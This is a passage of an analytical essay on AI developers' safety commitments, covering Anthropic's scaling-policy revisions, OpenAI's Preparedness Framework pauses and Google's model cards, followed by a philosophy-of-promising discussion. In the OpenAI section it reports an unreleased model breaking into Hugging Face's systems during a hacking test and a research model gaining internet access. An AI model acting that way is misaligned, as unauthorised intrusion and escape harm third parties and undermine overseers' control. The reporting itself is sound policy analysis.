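- It admits openly what the public is losing.

**Notice.** Each of the three changes took effect on the day Anthropic logged or announced it, and the company's own rules require no earlier notice. Thomas says that discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible inside the company by January 2025, yet the May 2025 version of the policy still opened with the old promise. Someone who relied on that promise when joining or defending the company that summer had no way of knowing it was in doubt. In Anthropic's favour, it announced version 3.0 before it had trained or released a model that the old policy would clearly have stopped, so critics had a chance to object before the change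 made a practical difference.

One question is whether the developer could have foreseen its reason for the change when it made the commitment. Anthropic has a fairly good case for changing the ASL-4 promise. It could plausibly have learned only by trying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, although it had warned in 2023 that accurate tests for ASL-4 might be hard to develop. Its case for narrowing the security standard is weaker. Anthropic argued that misuse of biological knowledge is more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from an insider stealing the weights. That may be correct, but Anthropic cited no new discovery and could have made the same argument in 2023.

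Some of the reasons for dropping the pause were harder to foresee than others. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like", and few people in 2023 could have been sure how American politics would change. But competition was foreseeable, and Anthropic's footnote about a "race to the bottom" shows that it had considered rivals with weaker safeguards and decided, at the time, not to treat them as an excuse.

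**Timing.** Both 2025 changes fail this test. Anthropic abandoned the ASL-4 promise about seven weeks before it released its first model with ASL-3 protections, which was when the promise would have applied. It excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard eight days before that release. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have missed the old standard, but a company confident of meeting a rule rarely needs to relax it a week before it applies.

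Version 3.0 is a closer call. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher levels, and no model had forced a pause. But under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on sabotage risk from its strongest models, which covered some of the same ground, but the requirement it removed was close to taking effect.

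**A substitute of similar strength.** Anthropic replaced its promise to define ASL-4 with a promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise is weaker because the company can reconsider its thresholds and still leave the next level vague. Anthropic did add some new thresholds, but in February 2026 it acknowledged that its higher levels were still "largely undefined". It offered no replacement for the insider protections because it thought those protections were unnecessary.

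The Risk Reports and Roadmaps are much more substantial. Williams and Freund think that no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But the old commitment gave Anthropic a reason to stop, whereas now the company can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptably high and still go ahead. It has traded a constraint for more disclosure. I would not call that similar strength, and neither do Williams and Freund, who say only that the new documents help to compensate.

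**Open admission.** Anthropic was most open about version 3.0. It explained which parts of its original plan had failed and said plainly that it could not commit to following its own recommendations unilaterally, though Kaplan's remark about the U-turn made this admission less clear. The company was less frank in 2025. Its update page called the March revision "minor updates" and described the new promise without mentioning the old one, which appeared only in the changelog inside the policy. The page described the change to the security standard accurately, but called it "a minor revision" to a footnote.

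Version 3.0, the 2026 change that attracted the most anger, was therefore the one Anthropic handled most openly. The two smaller changes in 2025 look worse on timing and candour, so they give a critic mainly concerned with honesty more to complain about. Version 3.0 still wasn't harmless, because the promise to pause mattered far more than the other two promises.

None of the three changes was automatically a breach, because Anthropic's rules allowed it to amend the policy. But Anthropic did break its ASL-4 promise if it developed an ASL-3 model while that promise was in force, which was until 31 March 2025. Whether it did is an open question that depends on when Claude Opus 4 first showed signs of reaching ASL-3. Anthropic has said it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them.

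### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its control over the model's behaviour, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had also held back some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* reports (Johnson, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that he hoped "to formalize over time".

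Anthropic's six-week pause counts against the view that it gave up the commitment because it would never slow down on its own. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Six weeks is probably less than he had in mind, and investors did not seem to think the pause very costly, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development in general as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

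Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could have resumed training after a pause only by putting specified safeguards in place or by showing that its tests had raised a false alarm. This time, Amodei has said the company may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Someone who thinks the company has resumed too early will be able to criticize the decision, but not to show that it broke a rule.

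## Which other commitments have been kept, weakened or broken?

Anthropic's scaling policy has attracted the most study, but critics also accuse OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of dropping other promises that became awkward to keep. Some of these charges are much better supported than others. The companies have also kept a few commitments at real expense, which critics mention less often.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

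In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and pledged a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", to controlling AI systems much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One person said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the final year.

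These people spoke anonymously, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it told Axios that it would integrate the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). That summer, members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether the company would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was doing so, and that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated this in a post reproduced by NDTV.

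OpenAI has a point about the wording. In 2023 it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, and it gave itself until July 2027. But it promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described its work on misuse, bias and other problems with current models as separate. Altman's version is much easier to keep because it covers "safety efforts" of any kind.

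The pledge also gets easier to meet every year, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 is small compared with what it uses now. In August 2026 the company estimated that monitoring its models for bad behaviour added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. If it can count routine safeguards like this monitoring, it could meet the target without doing the research it announced.

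Whether OpenAI has kept the literal pledge is therefore disputed, and only its own records could settle the question. But if Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI denied the team the resources that any reader of the announcement would have expected the team to have.

### A clause about rivals

OpenAI weakened a different commitment in April 2025, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the company said it might adjust its safety standards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

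A reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI protects few people by refusing to help attack a hospital's computers if a competitor's model will already help anyone do it. But two companies that each have an exception like this can end up citing each other's releases, and the least careful developer then influences everyone's standards. Anthropic had added a similar exception in October 2024.

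OpenAI published the change and gave its reasons, so this was a revision rather than a breach. The public would not learn that OpenAI had used the exception unless the company kept its promise to say so.

### Did OpenAI have to pause?

The framework's strictest rule, which requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, became relevant in August 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

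An unreleased OpenAI model then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the model's hacking ability. Separately, around the same time, OpenAI announced its doubts about a different model, Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. It said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

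Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down work on Astra. This is broadly right, because a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. But the rule requires a "halt", and some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and did not confirm this until 1 September. It could also reply that the rule allows work to resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards, but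 outsiders cannot tell whether it had done so before it let the work continue.

The rule explains the two-week pause less well. OpenAI later linked that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, but it had not rated the responsible model Critical. Altman defended the company's actions by citing a more general promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety work (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

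OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The halt rule depends on a model's capabilities, so an escape alone would not trigger it.

OpenAI appears to have kept its commitment on Astra, if "halt" allows work under stricter controls, and to have done more than the rule required in the other pauses. OpenAI said the August security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic said in August that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

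OpenAI began rewriting the framework in the same month that it first had to apply the Critical level, so critics have good reason to be suspicious. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the changes OpenAI had already made moved towards stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards. The rewrite therefore looks different from relaxing a rule just before it applies.

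### Google's missing safety reports

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety test results, on its significant new models. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, to the public without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google said the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

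Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one later that month. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

Calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse, since the pledge covered public releases and ordinary users could already try the model. The pledge set no deadline, but a safety report is most useful when people start using the model. Google broke the commitment, as ordinarily understood, for about three weeks and then fulfilled it. The lapse was small, but if the label were accepted as an excuse, any company could use it to avoid the duty for months.

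The Deep Think case is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and this update plainly did.

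When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that its further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

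If Google did run the further tests, it probably kept its promise to evaluate the update. Gallagher has stronger evidence on disclosure, because for a week Google pointed users of a much more capable system to tests of its predecessor. Whether Google broke its framework is still disputed, but Google could settle much of this by publishing the dates and results of the tests.

### What Anthropic led people to expect

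Some of the most serious complaints about Anthropic concern expectations it created outside its scaling policy. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long compilation of these complaints and concluded that the company was untrustworthy.

One complaint is that Anthropic's leaders gave people the impression that the company would not push the frontier by releasing models more capable than anyone else's. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood this to be the company's policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern got the same impression from a conversation with Dario Amodei in 2022. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier.

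Some Anthropic employees have said that staying behind was a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment, and no public document contains an explicit promise to do so. The company wrote in 2023 that it must "make every effort" to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but this leaves a lot of room for judgment. The recollections of investors and others are still good evidence that Amodei said something reassuring. Without a record of his words, nobody can establish whether he broke a promise, described a plan that later changed, or let his listeners believe more than he had said.

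The record on regulation is clearer. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and auditing during training, and that models should have to meet certain standards before release. A year later California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue those that failed to follow them. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the provisions for enforcement before harm had occurred, drop a proposed new state agency, and focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes.

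Anthropic argued that the science was too young for detailed legal standards, and that applying its own policy for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of its requests, partly met three and rejected one. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. The governor vetoed the bill.

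Samin says that Anthropic tried to weaken the bill, tried to kill it, and behaved better than its competitors only because its staff objected. An Anthropic researcher replied that the first charge was complicated and the other two were false, because the company had been trying to turn a strong bill with no chance of becoming law into a weaker one that could pass. The governor vetoed the weaker bill, but that doesn't show which of them is right.

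Anthropic's public position weakened between 2023 and 2024, from supporting standards that a model must meet before release to supporting penalties after a disaster. Its competitors OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Samin himself says that the other companies, apart from xAI, behaved much worse than Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the later California bill that gave safety frameworks legal force.

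### How well does Samin's list hold up?

Samin's compilation is strongest where readers can check the documents. For example, Samin says Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 was already missing from the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, although the company's changelog didn't record the change until March 2025. If so, Anthropic was even less open about that revision than it seemed.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that the fines in New York's RAISE Act were a real risk to smaller companies, though the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computing power. Samin calls this a lie. The warning was misleading, but it was a lie only if Clark knew it was false, and the compilation contains only an inference that he did.

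Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected that "untrustworthy" means very little unless the critic says compared with whom. He argued that a useful critique would name a standard and show that Anthropic had fallen short of it. He also thought Samin made it hard to separate evidence from inference. An Anthropic employee said that private information supported a very different conclusion but did not share it, so readers cannot assess it.

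Samin asked critics to identify factual errors and corrected some that they found, including a supposed quotation from an Anthropic employee that was someone else's recollection of a conversation. Most of the documented facts held up. Ngo's objection weakens the conclusion more than these errors do, because a list of one company's failings cannot show whether that company is less reliable than the others.

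### Commitments kept at a cost

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence about the company than a promise that was easy to keep, because keeping its limits was expensive. The company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It had already been supplying the Pentagon and did not refuse military work in general.

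The government would not accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. According to a November 2026 briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing and has not given up the restrictions. This is a clear case of a company keeping a commitment under pressure, although outsiders cannot see how the military uses Claude in classified systems.

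Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview was also costly, but no promise required it. In April 2026 the company judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Under the scaling policy it had adopted in February, Anthropic could have released the model with whatever protections it thought sufficient. In June it released a safer version to the public, and a product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

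Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, although sceptics can argue that calling a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising. Epoch AI, a research group, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A critic who compares companies only with their promises would give Anthropic no credit for forgoing those sales.

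### Why a list of breaches misleads

| Commitment | What the company did | Its reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing power for controlling superhuman AI | Reportedly gave the team far less | The pledge covers all safety work | Disputed |
| OpenAI: its own safeguards, whatever rivals do | Added an exception for rivals in 2025 | It would relax them only under set conditions | Weakened |
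| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Paused some Astra work and continued the rest under new controls | Safeguards were in place before release | Kept, on a generous reading of "halt" |
| Google: publish safety reports on major models | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card three weeks late | The release was experimental | Broken, then repaired |
| Google: evaluate major upgrades | Published no new evaluation with Deep Think | It had done further tests | Disputed |
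| Anthropic: not to push the frontier | Released frontier models from 2024 | This was never an explicit commitment | Disputed |
| Anthropic: support for binding safety standards | Opposed most enforcement before harm in SB 1047 | The science was too young | Weakened |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Held to them despite the Pentagon's sanctions | It stands by them | Kept |

Adding up these verdicts would give a misleading ranking of the companies. Most of the cases became known because somebody complained, so they underrepresent kept commitments, which rarely draw complaints or news coverage.

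The Midas Project's Watchtower records changes to safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher draws on it to argue that commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with releasing a model. The recorded cases show that this happens but not how often, because Watchtower does not count promises that were kept. OpenAI's delay of Astra, a few months after Gallagher wrote, is a counterexample to the argument.

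A company that makes more promises is also likely to break more of them. Suppose that every company has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking each promise. A company that has made 40 promises then has an 87 per cent chance of breaking at least one, while a company that has made four has a 19 per cent chance. The first will look much worse in the news, although the two are equally reliable. Anthropic has made many more detailed promises than Mistral, so it is likely to have more breaches even if it is no less honest.

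Some breaches never come to light, so critics should not simply discount the ones they know about. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, and Kahn reports that those who broke them could lose their vested shares. Anthropic also used such agreements in some severance deals, and some of them barred people from revealing that the agreement existed. Both companies have since said they would drop these terms. Kept promises can also go unnoticed. The public learned of OpenAI's August pause mainly because OpenAI announced it.

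A fairer comparison would list every promise each company made, before anyone knows which ones it has broken, and then check them all. Wang and colleagues did roughly this for the White House pledges and found that OpenAI and Anthropic ranked ahead of the other companies, which a reader would hardly have guessed from reports of broken promises alone.

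## Is it worse to break a promise than never to make one?

Even a complete record of kept and broken promises would not show how much blame a broken one deserves. In the earlier example, two companies each release, without safeguards, a model that can help make a dangerous pathogen, one in breach of its published policy and the other having published nothing. If both knew the same things about their models, the company with the policy behaved worse, because it also broke its word. But that extra wrong is usually small compared with the danger, and what the silent company hid or refused to find out can outweigh it.

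### Three wrongs in one release

Such a release can involve up to three wrongs. Endangerment means exposing people to a serious risk without a good enough reason. Broken assurance means failing to do what one led others to count on. Deception means leading people to believe something false. The table applies these to the two companies and to two others that handled the same model safely.

| What the company did | Endangerment | Broken assurance | Deception |
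|---|---|---|---|
| Promised safeguards, released the model without them | yes | yes | if it never meant the promise, or hid that it had dropped it |
| Promised nothing, released the model without safeguards | yes | no | if it misled people in some other way |
| Promised safeguards and used them | no | no | if it misled people about its motives |
| Promised nothing, used safeguards anyway | no | no | no |

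Both dangerous releases count as endangerment because the duty not to endanger people does not depend on a promise. A factory that poisons a river is still at fault even if it never promised to keep the water clean. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject (summarized in Pomona College's course notes, *Criticism of Hume on Promises*, 2023). Anyone a pathogen might reach could reasonably reject a principle that let companies endanger people as long as the companies had promised nothing.

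Deception matters much less when nobody is in danger. Kittay (1982), in *On Hypocrisy*, describes a sexist employer who hires a well-qualified woman and treats her properly, but only to impress somebody else. Kittay asks whether he is not morally better than an open sexist who would have refused her the job. Similarly, a developer's executives might privately think catastrophic risk is nonsense but apply every safeguard because customers like safeguards. They would mislead people about their motives but protect them as well as a sincere company would, at least until customers stopped caring.

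It may still seem odd that a good policy can make a company's conduct worse. Jeffers and Schaefer (2025), in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, observe that people normally judge words and actions by adding up the value of each:

M = m(words) + m(action)

Most people judge hypocrites more harshly than others who do the same wrong, but this arithmetic favors them. It ranks a shoplifter who speaks up for human rights above one who does not, and it makes a dangerous release look better with a good policy attached. The broken assurance explains the harsher judgment. The policy was harmless in itself, but it led people to expect something that the company then denied them by going ahead with the release. The arithmetic is still partly right, because the policy also gave critics a standard to use against the company, which they lacked against the company that promised nothing.

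### Hypocrisy, weakness and an honest change of mind

Suppose a developer promises that outside testers will examine its next model before release, then releases the model without them. If it never intended to let them in, it was hypocritical. If it meant the promise but gave way when a rival's launch threatened its sales, it showed weakness of will. If it came to believe that outside testing was leaking dangerous information, it had an honest change of mind. Szabados and Soifer (1999), in *Hypocrisy, Change of Mind, and Weakness of Will*, note that all three typically involve a gap between word and deed but do not seem morally equivalent, and that the boundaries between them are fuzzy.

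Philosophers also disagree about how much the word "hypocrisy" covers. Bartel (2019), in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, argues that every case is either deception or weakness of will (akrasia). One of Bartel's examples of deception is Valmont, the seducer in *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, who does good deeds so that a virtuous woman will see them. An example of weakness of will is a gambler who sincerely thinks gambling is wrong and feels guilty after every bet. If Bartel is right, hypocrisy is not a separate wrong, and the table needs no fourth column for it.

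Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, use the word "hypocrisy" more narrowly. They imagine Nina, who often lies but feels awful each time and blames herself as readily as she blames other liars. They don't consider her a hypocrite, because she makes no exception for herself. Rossi, in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, also separates hypocrisy from weakness and from changes of mind, and suggests that hypocrites all present themselves as better than they are.

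A company's motives are hard to establish because the people who wrote a policy may be sincere and the people who override it may not be. The company's later conduct is better evidence. A company that has honestly changed its mind can say so before it acts, and one that has given in to pressure can admit it and accept some consequences. A company that keeps taking credit for a standard it has stopped meeting looks much more like a hypocrite. When Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, it was behaving more like Nina than like Valmont. Google admitted no failure when it explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental", which makes its motives harder to judge.

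A company can break a promise without much hypocrisy. xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty, but it had hardly presented itself as the careful developer. A company could also be hypocritical without breaking a promise, by calling itself responsible, making only commitments too vague to breach and rushing every release.

A long list of failures does not prove hypocrisy either. First Things' *What's So Bad About Hypocrisy?* makes the familiar point that people with strong moral convictions will inevitably sometimes fail to live up to them, and that the hypocrite adds pretence to the failure. Fritz and Miller treat repeated lapses as some evidence, but not proof, that a person feels no remorse. A developer with high standards that admits its many small lapses may be less hypocritical than one that denies a single lapse.

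### What a developer owes to people who relied on it

Scanlon's account of promising gives the clearest reason to think that breaking a safety commitment is an additional wrong. *Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn 2021) reproduces his central rule, Principle F. The rule applies to a company when it deliberately leads someone to expect that it will do something, knows that the person wants to be sure of it, and acts in order to make them sure, with all this out in the open between them. The company must then do the thing unless the person releases the company or it has some special justification, even if it never used the word "promise".

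Scanlon also proposes weaker rules about misleading people. As Pomona College's notes explain, a person can satisfy some of these by warning or compensating the other person, whereas Principle F requires them to do what they said. Principle F can apply even if the other person did not act on the assurance. One of Scanlon's examples is a man who asks someone to promise not to reveal an embarrassing secret, though he would have acted the same without the promise. An employee who trusted Anthropic's pause commitment could therefore have a complaint even if they would have taken the job anyway.

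Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, imagines a mother who asks her son to promise that he will look after his younger brother on a trip abroad. She wants some peace of mind, but mainly she wants the younger boy to be safe. Similarly, people want assurance about pathogens mostly because they do not want anyone to make them. Much of what is bad about breaking such a promise is therefore the danger itself, which the company that never promised creates too.

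The added harm of a broken promise is clearest in the choices people made because they believed it, such as shelving a strict law or turning down a job at a more cautious organisation. The silent company caused no such losses. If the shelved law would have prevented the release, the promise also made the public less safe, so the two companies did not create the same danger.

Scanlon holds that breaking a promise wrongs the person to whom it was made. A citizen who has never heard of a company's safety policy can complain about the danger but can hardly complain about a broken promise. Recruits have a stronger claim if managers praised the policy to them, as does a government that received the policy in answer to an official request.

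Lewinsohn thinks Principle F goes too far. In *Limited Assurance*, a father fears that his teenage son, Jacob, will join the army. Jacob reassures him by explaining that he does not want to, because he disapproves of the war, his shins hurt and he is in love. Then the relationship ends, Jacob learns more about the enemy, and he decides to enlist. Principle F seems to forbid this, because Jacob meant to reassure his father and succeeded. But Lewinsohn thinks Jacob does not owe it to his father to stay out of the army, because he only explained his reasons and did not promise anything.

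Jacob's case bears on the complaint that Anthropic's leaders led investors to think it would not push the frontier. If Dario Amodei only explained why racing ahead seemed unwise in 2022, Anthropic was in Jacob's position and could act differently once its reasons changed. It should still have corrected investors who were relying on his earlier explanation. Anthropic cannot use Jacob's excuse for the Responsible Scaling Policy, because there it wrote "we commit".

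A company can easily stay free to change its plans. Thomsen explains that, on Scanlon's view, a speaker need only add something like "I may change my mind", which is too small a burden for anyone to reasonably object to Principle F because of it. Anthropic did say that it would revise its policy, but it also said that most revisions would be incremental, so it only partly qualified the assurance.

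Special justifications for breaking a promise are narrower than companies might like. Lewinsohn lists Scanlon's examples, which include emergencies and promises made under threat, and considers adding sudden, dramatic events such as a pandemic. A competitor's launch fits these examples poorly because it is foreseeable.

There is an old puzzle about how a promise can assure anyone. People expect me to keep my promise because I am obliged to, but if I am obliged to because they expect it, the explanation is circular. Scanlon avoids the circle by arguing that misleading people about one's plans is wrong even before anyone makes a promise. Someone who promises shows that they take this wrong seriously, so the listener can infer that they have a settled intention. Thomsen reports that several critics doubt this provides the right kind of assurance. The critics might be right, because a company's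 leaders can have a settled intention in 2023 and lose it by 2026.

### Why a false signal deserves blame

Deception is a more serious charge than breaking a promise, and harder to prove. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) reproduces a principle that forbids getting people to do something by leading them to expect a return one does not intend to give, when they will foreseeably suffer a significant loss. A developer that recruited staff with a pause commitment it never meant to keep would violate this principle before it released anything. But a later breach does not show what the company intended when it made the promise.

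Jeffers and Schaefer offer a reason for blaming such deceivers that does not depend on how much harm each one does. They model hypocrisy as a game in which a vegan organisation is hiring for a comfortable job and wants a committed vegan. Chance determines whether the applicant is a vegan or a meat-eater, and only she knows which. She tells the interviewer either that she is a vegan or that she thinks eating meat is fine, and the interviewer decides whether to hire her.

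Both kinds of applicant value the job at 1 and rejection at 0. The organisation gets 1 from hiring a real vegan, 0 from hiring a meat-eater, and an amount *a*, somewhere between 0 and 1, from hiring nobody. If applicants lose nothing by lying, meat-eaters will say they are vegans whenever it might get them the job, so the organisation learns nothing from the claim. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is a real vegan. Hiring is then worth *p* to the organisation on average, so it hires only if *p* is greater than *a*. If 40 per cent of applicants are real vegans and *a* is 0.6, it hires nobody, and real vegans miss out on a job that both they and the organisation would want them to have.

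Now suppose people punish anyone whose words and conduct do not match, which lowers the liar's payoff by *c*. A meat-eater who lies and gets the job ends up with 1 − *c*, compared with 0 for telling the truth. If *c* is less than 1, a meat-eater still does better by lying. If *c* is more than 1, only real vegans claim to be vegans, and the interviewer can believe them. Jeffers and Schaefer note that a severe enough punishment can work even when few liars are caught.

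Any AI developer can publish reassuring statements about safety, so if false claims go unpunished, an engineer choosing between developers will have trouble telling the careful ones from those that merely copy their language. Sincere safety-branded developers therefore have the most to gain from a norm against hypocrisy. This argument gives no reason to blame a company that made no safety claims, though that company may still deserve blame for the danger it creates.

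One weakness of the model when applied to AI is its assumption that an honest speaker has practically no chance of being punished. Jeffers and Schaefer concede in a footnote that intentions change, people make mistakes and critics make false accusations. Those exceptions matter a lot for a developer that has made dozens of promises about technology nobody has built yet. Blaming people also has drawbacks, so Jeffers and Schaefer recommend no more punishment than the deterrence justifies. They present the theory as plausible and leave testing it to future experiments.

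A speaker who admits in advance that they will fall short does not mislead anyone. When Anthropic said in 2026 that it could not commit to acting alone on its recommendations for the industry, it kept people from wrongly expecting that it would, but it could not undo the assurance it had given in 2023.

Judging someone a hypocrite is different from deciding whom to deal with. A vegan organisation would rather hire a real vegan who had pretended to eat meat than an honest meat-eater, while still thinking the vegan a hypocrite. An engineer can blame Anthropic for breaking a promise and still prefer it to a company that never saw any need for promises.

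Accusers can be insincere too. In the University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025), Schaefer says that knowing what the norm against hypocrisy is for helps people tell when someone is misusing it for political purposes. A critic who thinks catastrophic risk is imaginary, and would have released the model without hesitation, has little interest in keeping safety promises believable. But the accusation may still be accurate, and may deter other companies from making false claims.

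### Does knowing about the danger make it worse?

Some critics hold Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe against it, because a company that thinks its product could kill thousands and releases it anyway is taking the risk knowingly. Ethics and criminal law usually treat this as worse than failing to notice a risk.

This argument depends on what a company knew, so it applies whether or not the company promised anything. It covers xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for years. It even covers Mistral, whose leaders play down the danger but can hardly claim they had not heard of it, since the company signed the Seoul commitments.

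Simons's essay *Negligence*, about when creating a risk is wrong, uses a partly mythical version of the Ford Pinto case. A carmaker discovers that it could prevent 180 deaths by burning if it strengthened the fuel tanks of 12.5 million cars for $11 each, about $137 million in total. Suppose it sells the cars unchanged, and a rival sells cars with the same tank but never tests it. Unlike the first carmaker, the rival doesn't know that people will burn, but it could have found out, and its customers are in just as much danger.

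If companies were to blame only for risks they knew about, a company could avoid blame by not running tests. Ignorance should therefore excuse a company only if a careful company in its place would also have been ignorant. Several developers publish their methods for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. A company that builds a comparable model without testing it has chosen not to know, and has accepted the risk however large it turns out to be. It may be somewhat less culpable than a company that saw a clear danger and ignored it, but it is still culpable.

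Warning people can also count in a developer's favour. We don't think worse of a surgeon for explaining the risks of an operation, and a public warning gives governments and hospitals time to prepare. But a patient can refuse the operation, while people who might catch an engineered disease can't refuse the risk. So although the warning makes the company more honest, it doesn't give the company permission to take that risk.

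### Can a company blame rivals for what it does itself?

Developers that present themselves as careful often criticise others for being reckless. When such a developer is reckless itself, critics may say it has lost its standing to blame, meaning its moral right to blame others. In Fritz and Miller's main example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the law school entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she can fairly ask who he is to blame her, even though she did cheat.

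In an influential 2010 article, R. Jay Wallace explained this by people's equal standing. Everyone has an interest in not being blamed. By blaming Kate, Jeff treats her as having lost her protection from blame, so he must give up his own for the same offence. If he spares himself, he treats his interests as more important than hers.

Fritz and Miller agree that equality is at stake, but they think the fault lies in how a person is disposed to blame. A hypocrite has broken a rule and is ready to blame others, but not himself, for breaking it, without a good reason for the difference. They argue that in doing so he rejects the idea that moral rules apply to everyone equally. Since that equality is what gives anyone the right to blame, he forfeits the right, as a son who disowns his parents forfeits his claim to their money. He can regain it by coming to judge himself as he judges others.

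Recommending industry rules that it will not promise to follow alone does not in itself make Anthropic hypocritical. A citizen can campaign for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra, because the increase would apply to them too. Anthropic would lose its standing if it blamed a rival for falling short of the recommended rules and then made excuses for doing the same.

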